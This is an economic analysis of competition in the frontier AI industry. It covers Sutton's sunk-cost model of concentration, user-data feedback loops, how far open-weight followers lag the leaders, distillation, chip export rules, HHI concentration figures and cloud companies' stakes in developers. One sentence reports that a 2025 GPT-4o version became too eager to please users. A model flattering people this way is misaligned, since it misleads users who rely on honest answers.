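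But their estimate counts only the training run as a fixed cost. They attribute the losses of frontier developers mainly to investment in research and growth, as if that spending were optional. Suppose research and training together cost $10 billion, and answering queries costs another $5 billion. A second developer that repeats the research and training raises the total from $15 billion to $25 billion, or by two-thirds.

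The cost of competing in frontier AI includes research, because a developer that stops doing it soon has an outdated model. In the theory of the industry presented in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), customers care how a model compares with its rivals, so each improvement by one developer makes the others' existing models less valuable. Even a leader has to keep investing to keep its position. The cost of taking part is therefore closer to an annual research budget than to the price of one training run.

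### Why a larger market may not make room for more firms

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. If every firm faces the same fixed cost, such as a plant of efficient size, a larger market has room for more firms, as it did in chicken processing. But as a market grows, firms spend more on endogenous sunk costs, such as the seed companies' research budgets, because a better product is worth more to its maker in a larger market.

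Suppose customers spend a fixed total S on a product, and n equal firms sell it. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total output. A firm with a small share of the market loses little when its extra output lowers the price, so it keeps expanding. With more firms, the price is therefore closer to marginal cost. In this model, each firm keeps 1/n of its revenue after paying its marginal costs. Its revenue is S/n, so it earns S/n² toward its fixed cost F.

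Firms enter as long as S/n² is more than F. The number that survive is therefore about √(S/F).

| Total spending (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Firms that survive | Revenue per firm | Earnings before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 16 |

If the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, the number of firms doubles from five to ten, but if the fixed cost also quadruples, the number stays at five.

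The fixed cost might rise because a firm can gain by making a better model. In the second row, ten firms each spend 4 and break even. Suppose one of them raises its model's quality by 10 percent, as customers value it, and this increases its development cost by 84 percent, from 4 to about 7.4. Customers shift toward the better model, and in Sutton's version of the game its maker now earns about 12.2 before its fixed cost. The other nine earn about 3.4 each, which doesn't cover the 4 they spent, so they have to match the improvement or leave. The process stops when five firms remain and each spends 16.

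In that model the number of surviving firms, n, satisfies n + 1/n − 2 = β/2, where β measures how steeply cost rises with quality. Doubling quality multiplies the cost by 2 to the power β, which is 6.4 in the example. The number of survivors doesn't depend on the size of the market. More firms survive when cost rises more steeply with quality, because outspending rivals then brings less advantage.

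Goldstein and Salib argue that frontier developers face this difficulty, since doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. They say this helps explain why followers can stay close to the leaders. In Sutton's formula, about five firms survive if doubling quality costs 100 times as much, and about seven if it costs 1,000 times as much. So even steeply diminishing returns leave room for only a handful of firms, though more than one.

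The accuracy of these numbers depends on the assumed link between performance and what customers will pay. A small improvement might be worth a great deal if it makes a model reliable enough to do a job alone, which would lower β and leave fewer firms. Hao and Merrill studied a similar question for a single seller whose customers each need a certain quality before they will buy. They found that current training budgets maximise profit only if customers' willingness to pay for better models hardly diminishes as quality rises. But a developer with rivals may also spend more than a monopolist would, to win their customers.

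Hao and Merrill also found that cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make development cheaper. In their theory, a profit-maximising developer trains a larger model when chips become more efficient, and in the middle version of the theory the developer's training bill rises roughly in proportion to the chips' efficiency.

Recent growth fits Sutton's account reasonably well. OpenAI's revenue rose about 3.5-fold in 2025, while spending on frontier training had been growing about 3.1-fold a year. If S and F grew at those rates, the number of firms would rise by only about 6 or 7 percent a year. This comparison is crude because it uses one company's revenue and a trend from before 2025, but it suggests that the market can grow rapidly without adding many developers.

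The model also implies that each surviving firm spends 1/n of its revenue on fixed costs. If firms spend half their revenue on research and training, the industry has room for two, and if they spend a fifth, it has room for five. OpenAI's costs were 2.6 times its revenue in 2025, so it is far from that balance, and investors are paying the difference in the hope that the market will grow. The formula can also predict too many firms. In the seed industry, research budgets of about 10 percent of sales would have left room for ten equal firms, but mergers and patents helped to leave most of the corn seed market to four.

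### What if developers competed only on price?

Firms in Sutton's example decide how much to produce before they know the price, which is a fair description of developers that reserve chips years in advance. But if two developers had identical models and enough chips to serve everyone, fierce price competition could end in monopoly. Like the two ping-pong ball makers, neither could recover its fixed cost in a price war, so only one would remain.

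In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the industry was close to this kind of competition. People comparing answers from the top-ranked and fourth-ranked models would prefer the top-ranked model's answer only about 58 percent of the time, and many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that prices for frontier models have since stayed well above that cost, or that demand has exceeded the supply of chips.

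Differences between models would help explain this. Goldstein and Salib note that some users prefer the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and that one model may be better at mathematics and another at coding. Customers may then pay for two or three models, even if one is better on average.

Du's price data seem to support this view. From 2020 to 2026 the prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while the prices of the most expensive models, which Du calls flagships, followed no steady downward trend. But Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, which exaggerates the contrast. A leading model whose price fell below $5 would drop out of the group, and the average for the remaining models would stay high.

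### Does user data give the leader a lasting advantage?

Narechania also argued that the first successful product collects fresher and more relevant data from its customers than any competitor can. That data improves the model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. If this loop were strong enough, one firm could win the whole market even if training were cheap and rival models differed.

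Zhang and Zhang work out when a small lead would grow until one firm dominates. User data becomes less useful over time as customers' needs change and models improve. If a developer gathers useful data faster than its old data goes stale, its lead keeps growing. If the data goes stale faster, several firms can coexist. Their result comes from theory and simulation, so it identifies which rates to measure but doesn't establish which is faster in AI.

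Korinek and Vipra doubt that the effect is as strong as it was for social media. A person who uses ChatGPT gains little when someone else joins, and user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that extra data can even favour firms that are behind if the value of each addition falls quickly enough. For example, a developer that goes from one million conversations to two million may learn much more than one that goes from 900 million to 901 million.

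Goldstein and Salib go further and consider user data almost irrelevant to progress today. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a difficult mathematics question many times, for instance, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments. Goldstein and Salib also point out that training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as when OpenAI had trouble in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that had become too eager to please.

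Their claim has exceptions, some of which they acknowledge. A model learning an electrician's work might have to watch real jobs by video and direct a person's hands, because no virtual environment would be realistic enough. Records of how people use AI at work could also help engineers design practice problems. When a programmer rejects one version of some code and accepts another, the AI developer learns which attempt succeeded.

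The evidence from 2026 counts against the strong version of the loop. ChatGPT had by far the largest audience for several years, so OpenAI should have pulled ahead if the number of users were decisive. Du estimates that its market share instead fell from 65 percent in early 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026. Anthropic never had a consumer audience of that size, yet it took in more money in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI did in all of 2025.

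A narrower feedback loop, in which data from skilled users improves a model and attracts more of them, is still possible. Anthropic sells heavily to programmers and businesses, and data from a few million people doing skilled work may be more useful for training than data from hundreds of millions asking everyday questions. Many businesses refuse to let suppliers train on their records, which should limit this advantage. But we can't tell from market shares and revenue how much of a firm's success comes from better data and how much from better research.

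If Goldstein and Salib are right about practice environments, one firm is less likely to dominate the market, but entry isn't necessarily easier for newcomers. Engineers build an environment once, and its cost stays the same however many customers use the finished model. A developer with ten times the revenue can therefore afford many more environments, much as the largest car makers could afford more research than their small competitors.

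## Can followers catch up cheaply enough to keep the market open?

A developer that can't match the leaders' research budgets can wait a few months and copy what the leaders have worked out. These followers, most of them Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, are about four to eight months behind the best public models. That is close enough to hold down prices for routine work, but it protects buyers less on long and difficult tasks. The followers also need chips and knowledge that the US government and the leading developers can partly cut off.

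### The fast-follower argument

Goldstein and Salib accept that only three or four companies work at the frontier and that staying there is very expensive. They argue that these companies still can't charge monopoly prices for long, because capability rises slowly with computing power. If doubling a model's performance takes 100 times as much computing power, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader on computing power gets about 71 percent of the leader's performance. If doubling takes 1,000 times as much, it gets about 79 percent.

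Training methods also improve. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months. On that trend, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. The leader can therefore charge a high price only for tasks that cheaper models can't do yet.

In one thought experiment, the cost of laying railroad track in the nineteenth century halves every eight months. Within a few years, a second company could have built a parallel line for a fraction of what the first had paid, then competed on price. In reality, a follower had to pay the full cost of its line. But the comparison with AI is incomplete, because a cheap second line would have reached the same city as the first, while a cheap copy of last year's model has to compete with the leader's newer one.

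### What DeepSeek spent

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek. OpenAI released GPT-4, which cost it over $100 million, in March 2023. DeepSeek released V3, a better model, 21 months later and reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. If costs had only followed the trend of halving every eight months, matching GPT-4 would still have cost about $16 million by then.

But V3 was behind the frontier when it was released. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and V3 scores 133. OpenAI's o1, which came out a week before V3, scores 143.

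In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and technology shares fell sharply. The company later said R1 cost $294,000 to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was on top of roughly $6 million for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Like most published training costs, both figures leave out the research that made the final runs cheap. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

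*The End of the Foundation Model Era* treats $6 million as the whole cost of R1 and calls it about a thousandth of what Anthropic's chief executive had projected for frontier training. This compares the cost of one company's final training runs with another company's forecast. The gap in computation is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as many arithmetic operations as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

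Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published costs leave out research too, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. They are right about V3, but it soon became outdated, and a follower that wants to stay only six months behind has to keep doing research. Epoch AI found that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), used much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

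DeepSeek has run into the same problem. Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said that the company postponed work on generating images and other media because it was short of computing power and cash. In April 2026 it began looking for outside money to train larger models and keep its researchers. Fortune (2026) cites reports that the funding round would value the company at $20 billion.

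Matching an earlier frontier model is still much cheaper than training a new one. In a scenario from computer scientist Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, and matching the previous frontier costs about one-fortieth as much. Part of the saving comes from starting with an open-weight model that someone else paid to train.

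### How many months behind?

Researchers measure a follower's lag by finding the older closed model that its newest model matches. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not better by more than statistical error. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average for 2023 to October 2025 was about three months.

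The average difference in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine sets of tasks in five fields, including two that are not public. It estimated each model's ability by assuming that the chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. On that scale, if V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same week, has about a 93 percent chance. V4 seemed only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report.

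Results for a single model can vary just as much. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with older closed models. CAISI tested its general ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking, both in short exercises and in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averaged four newer tests of programming, web research and office work. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a popular index that combines about ten tests.

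| Who measured GLM-5.2 | What they tested | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Popular combined index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Programming, research and office work | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

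The most recent measurements are at the longer end of this range. In October 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A month earlier, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests, but it has grown slightly on Epoch AI's general index. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Their own figures show only an approximate halving, since open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, then 4.8 and 6 months to match the two leading models of the next era.

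All these estimates probably make the followers look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

### Prices for the same capability

Epoch AI compared the price per token of models with equal performance. Between April 2023 and March 2025, that price fell more than tenfold, though the rate varied by task. A tenfold fall over that period means prices halved about every seven months, close to the estimated rate for training costs.

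Followers may not be the only reason prices have fallen. Goldstein and Salib point to OpenAI's own prices, which fell from $10 per million input tokens for o3 to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. They date o3 to January 2025, but it came out in April, so the eightfold drop took less than four months. Competition with Google and Anthropic could also have forced OpenAI to cut its prices.

A follower's apparent price advantage depends on which closed model it is compared with. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven sets of tasks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that in July 2026 the median leading open model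 was about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2 at list prices, and the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper.

The leaders also sell cheap models, and customers who need a model for routine work can choose among many suppliers. Market power, if there is any, will show up in the price of the best models.

### What six months cost a buyer

A six-month lag hardly matters to a company that uses AI to sort customer emails, because last year's models could already do that. It matters more on long tasks, where small differences in accuracy compound. If one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent, and a single mistake ruins the job, then over 32 steps the better model succeeds 72 percent of the time and the other 19 percent.

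Real models can recover from some mistakes, but tests show a similar pattern. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, averaged 11 steps, so followers are improving quickly even on long tasks.

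Paying extra for the better model can make sense when failures are expensive. AISI recorded a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Suppose those prices held for office work and each failure cost $100 of an employee's time. GLM-5.2 would then save money only if its failure rate were less than about nine percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's.

Test scores don't capture everything buyers want, either. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They think this is partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around its model, and largely because tests are an imperfect guide to real work. Lambert (2026) likewise objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the lag doesn't show which abilities are behind.

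Cheaper models were only months behind Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, but the company's revenue in that period suggests that many customers will pay for a lead that short.

### Learning from the leaders' outputs

Followers keep up despite having far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Better ideas can't easily make up the difference, because the leaders can afford more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Followers can copy the leaders' ideas, as when academics came close to reproducing Google's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy followers too, and followers that publish their work make this easy.

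Training on a rival's answers, loosely called distillation, gives followers a clearer advantage. The follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, gaining some of the benefit of the leader's research without paying for it. Google has complained that one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from Claude.

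The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. About 4 billion tokens of R1's answers are enough to pass much of its reasoning ability to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The American open model Olmo 3 used distillation along with other methods to beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it.

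Distillation works less well the smaller the copy is. R1 answered 71.5 percent of graduate-level science questions in a test set correctly, a slightly smaller copy answered 62.1 percent, and a copy with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters answered 33.8 percent. Followers also still have to build their own practice problems if their models are to reason well across many kinds of task. Nobody can copy answers from a model that a leader has not yet released, so distillation helps followers catch up much more than it helps them overtake.

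### Access to chips

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek received its chips before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder. Chinese chips are a partial substitute. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that, according to Huawei, DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4 Flash, the smaller version of its latest model. DeepSeek charges up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for Flash and attributes the difference to a shortage of high-end computing power.

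Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

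Longer intervals between releases would leave buyers further behind the frontier even if each new model came out as close to it as before. Suppose a follower's models are six months behind at release. If it releases one every six months, its newest model is between six and twelve months behind, nine on average. If it releases one a year, the average lag is twelve months, and it reaches eighteen just before each release. Several followers with staggered releases would shorten the wait, but the rule affects all the Chinese ones. All published measurements of the lag predate the rule.

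Epoch AI expects the gap in computing power facing Chinese companies to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years. It considers the long run uncertain, and these companies might smuggle chips or make better ones.

### Free models and withheld ones

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets any hosting company sell access to it. Competition among hosts then pushes the price toward the cost of running the model, which leaves the developer little money for training, so the funding usually has to come from elsewhere. Meta could draw on its advertising income and DeepSeek on the hedge fund that founded it, while Z.ai and MiniMax raised money by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

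These sponsors can change their minds. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but in April 2026 the company released its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. Alibaba has also shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after DeepSeek's success. A follower that stops publishing its weights can still compete with the leaders, but buyers can't move its new models to a cheaper host.

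Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so buyers will always have a cheap alternative for anything GLM-5.3 can do. A business that uses AI is therefore like a farmer who buys the same tractor as the neighbours, only later. A developer that wants to sell its own models can't buy the leaders' methods in the same way, so it has to train each model itself, as a railroad had to build its own line, though the cost of training falls every year.

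The tractor comparison also depends on the maker selling its best machines. Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety or competitive reasons. The models they do release can come out months after training ends. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training, and that the gap for Claude Fable was about 114 days if its training ended in mid-February 2026. During those months, followers can't learn from a model's answers, but its maker can use it for its own research.

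## How concentrated is the AI industry now, layer by layer?

Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of the processors that run advanced AI, and three companies sell about 61 percent of the world's cloud computing. For AI models, the HHI, a standard measure of market concentration, ranges from about 490 to more than 5,500 depending on what one counts. By revenue, the model market is very probably highly concentrated. Cloud companies also own large stakes in the leading developers, which market shares don't show.

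### Chips

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at most steps of the AI supply chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), mostly using 2025 market shares. The chip and model figures below come from that work. The cloud figure uses the research firm Synergy's market shares for the third quarter of 2026, as reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' queries to models from many companies.

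| Market | Largest share (percent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced circuits | 100 (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90 (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| AI processors | 86 (Nvidia) | at least 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor | 57 | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 26 (Amazon) | about 1,360 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19 | 1,149 |

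Buyers can partly avoid Nvidia. Anthropic reported signing a deal for five gigawatts of Google's own AI chips in a May 2026 funding announcement published by its investor GIC. But TSMC makes those chips as well as Nvidia's, so a buyer who switches still depends on the same manufacturer.

A near-monopoly on an input doesn't always raise the final product's price much. Akimitsu points out that a more expensive input raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a metal makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price adds about 1 percent. China produces about 99 percent of the world's newly refined gallium, but gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so the danger is that supply stops. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. In contrast, hardware makes up most of the full cost of running an AI model, so a high price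 for processors raises costs for everyone who uses AI.

### Cloud computing

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent, Google 16 percent, and Alibaba and Oracle 4 percent each. Adding the squares of all the shares Haranas lists gives an HHI of about 1,360, well below the 1,800 threshold.

The index has fallen slightly. The three leaders contributed 1,293 points in 2026, down from 1,410 a year earlier, as Google gained share and Amazon lost it. The market doubled in two years, which left room for newcomers. Anthropic now has 2 percent of the market, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, has 3 percent. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle for profits and some to merge.

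These shares cover everything companies run in the cloud, including websites and payroll. Oracle has only 4 percent of the cloud market but about $300 billion in signed contracts for AI computing, or 19 percent of the total, according to a tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). All of that $300 billion comes from OpenAI. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that buyers may never reach.

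The buyers in this market are more concentrated than the sellers. OpenAI accounts for 47 percent of the contract value and Anthropic for 43 percent, which gives an HHI of about 4,000 on the buying side. If either ran short of money, its suppliers would have trouble finding another customer of that size.

### Did the model market become competitive?

Du estimates that the HHI for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. The four largest developers' combined share fell from about 95 percent to 81 percent.

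OpenAI's decline accounts for the whole fall in the index. Its share went from 65 to 34 percent, which cut its contribution from 4,225 points to 1,156, a drop of 3,069. The index fell by only 2,472 points because other developers grew.

Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" and concludes that it is correcting itself, which makes antitrust action less urgent. But Du's threshold for high concentration, 2,500, comes from guidelines that the US agencies replaced in 2023. The index was above the current threshold of 1,800 at every date Du measured.

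The market shares are also less precise than they look. Du had list prices for hundreds of models but no data on how much customers bought, so Du estimated the shares from proxies. The 13 percent for DeepSeek is hard to believe as a share of revenue. If OpenAI's 34 percent matched its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, DeepSeek would have taken in about $5 billion, yet in April 2026 it was short of cash and seeking outside funding. The figure might be closer to DeepSeek's share of usage, since its models are cheap. The downward trend is probably real, because OpenAI had few rivals in early 2023, but the 2026 level is a rough guess.

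### Five ways to measure the same market

Akimitsu's measures produce very different results from Du's and from one another. The last column shows how many firms (or countries) with equal shares would produce the same index.

| What the measure counts | Period | HHI | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use on OpenRouter, by developer | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
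| Du's estimated market shares | early 2026 | 2,086 | 5 |
| Revenue, if OpenAI and Anthropic take 80 percent | late 2026 | at least 3,200 | 3 |
| Frontier models, by country | January–July 2026 | 5,539 | 2 |

Counting models gives the lowest figure because a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as ChatGPT's. The data set also defines "frontier" loosely. It includes 164 models released in 2025 alone, and only a handful of those could have been close to the most capable at the time.

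The country figure covers only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of roughly 4,000. Both figures matter to a government worried about foreign suppliers, but they are a poor guide to prices, because several Chinese developers can compete with one another as hard as they do with American ones.

OpenRouter measures what people use, but its customers are mostly programmers who shop around. Large companies are more likely to buy directly from a model developer or through their usual cloud provider. Chinese models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American models for 33 percent. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token, they would have accounted for only about 17 percent of spending.

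Revenue is the best of these measures for judging who can charge high prices, and the two leading developers' revenue is now fairly well known. The table shows their run rates, which are recent sales extrapolated to a full year. The figures for January and the summer come from You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic's latest figure comes from its stock-market filing, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from Parekh's *AI* (2026).

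| Run rate in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 30 percent |
| July–August | $65 billion | over $40 billion | 62 percent |
| October–November | $81 billion | about $70 billion | 54 percent |

Run rates make a growing company's revenue look higher than it has been. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, and outside parties have not checked its $81 billion run rate. OpenAI has published no comparable filing.

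The two leaders' shares alone would keep the index above 1,800 unless other developers had combined sales of more than about $100 billion a year. All of Google Cloud takes in about $123 billion a year, and much of that comes from storage and ordinary computing. So the market for paid access to models is very probably highly concentrated. But the leader changed within a few months, a risk no railroad or telephone company faced.

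### Applications

Akimitsu's index goes up to models but doesn't cover applications. A single figure for applications would mean little, because a coding assistant doesn't compete with a program that reads X-rays. Many firms seem to build on or use Anthropic's models. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million.

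Some of the best-known applications, however, belong to companies that also work in other layers. OpenAI owns ChatGPT, and Microsoft and Google build AI into the office software that millions of businesses use. A small firm selling an AI writing tool has to compete with these companies and may also rent its model or servers from one of them.

### Stakes, credits and contracts

Cloud companies have financed the leading AI developers in return for shares and future business. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on these partnerships. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the report's concerns that the deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace, and make it harder for new cloud companies and independent developers to compete. This summary comes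 from a critic of the deals, as Sharma wants antitrust agencies to undo the stakes.

Some of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them as revenue. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud, the investor records $8 billion in revenue. If the developer's value then doubles, the investor also records a $10 billion gain. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

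Investors also wanted to keep the developers' business away from rivals. Emails made public in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI show that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that a breakthrough was near. Microsoft invested in OpenAI anyway. Scott wrote that his "worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS", meaning that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's.

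The partnerships have changed since the FTC staff studied them. Microsoft now owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, can use its intellectual property until 2032 and receives a share of its revenue until 2030. OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, but its contract with Oracle is larger, so it no longer depends on one provider.

Anthropic has spread its business more widely. Amazon had invested $18 billion in it by June 2026, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon remains its main cloud provider, but Anthropic has committed to pay Google more. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic has to pay these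 sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, though only as the suppliers deliver it.

Suppliers are also lending Anthropic the money to buy from them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. A credit line from Amazon becomes available as the company delivers computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

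These contracts make it riskier to stay small. In November 2026 Anthropic put its total commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion was due in the twelve months after September. That $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay its suppliers.

Anthropic also depends on its suppliers to reach customers. Sales through cloud companies' online marketplaces made up 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Its filing lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both partners and competitors. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, owns the rival developer xAI.

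The investors have limited formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and that a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Contracts filed with the statement cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent. Fortune had estimated in June that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of shares.

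A stake in a rival can soften competition even without voting rights. If Google owned 10 percent of Anthropic and took $100 of profit from it by cutting prices, Google would bear $10 of that loss through its stake. The HHI doesn't capture this because it treats every firm as independent. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that customers can have a choice of many models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

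Public filings give an incomplete list of Anthropic's ties to its partners. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus does not name the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

### Could AI's owners keep more of the gains?

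Railroads, power companies and telephone carriers often failed to profit from the growth they made possible. Kshirsagar gives three reasons. They charged by weight, by kilowatt-hour or for capacity, at rates that regulators eventually limited. Their only sign of which customers were doing well was how much each one bought. They found it hard to enter their customers' businesses, because running a railroad, for example, doesn't teach a company how to farm.

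He argues that none of these limits holds for AI. No regulator caps the price of a query. Companies that run models can see which applications are growing and what their users ask for, and some already sell competing software. Netflix ran its own code on the servers it once rented from Amazon, whereas an AI application relies on the supplier's model for its reasoning, so the supplier can claim more of the application's value.

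How much of its customers' profits a developer can take depends on how far it can raise the price before they leave. Charging for usage, as railroads also did, is not enough by itself, because a query costs the same whether it earns the customer a dollar or a million dollars.

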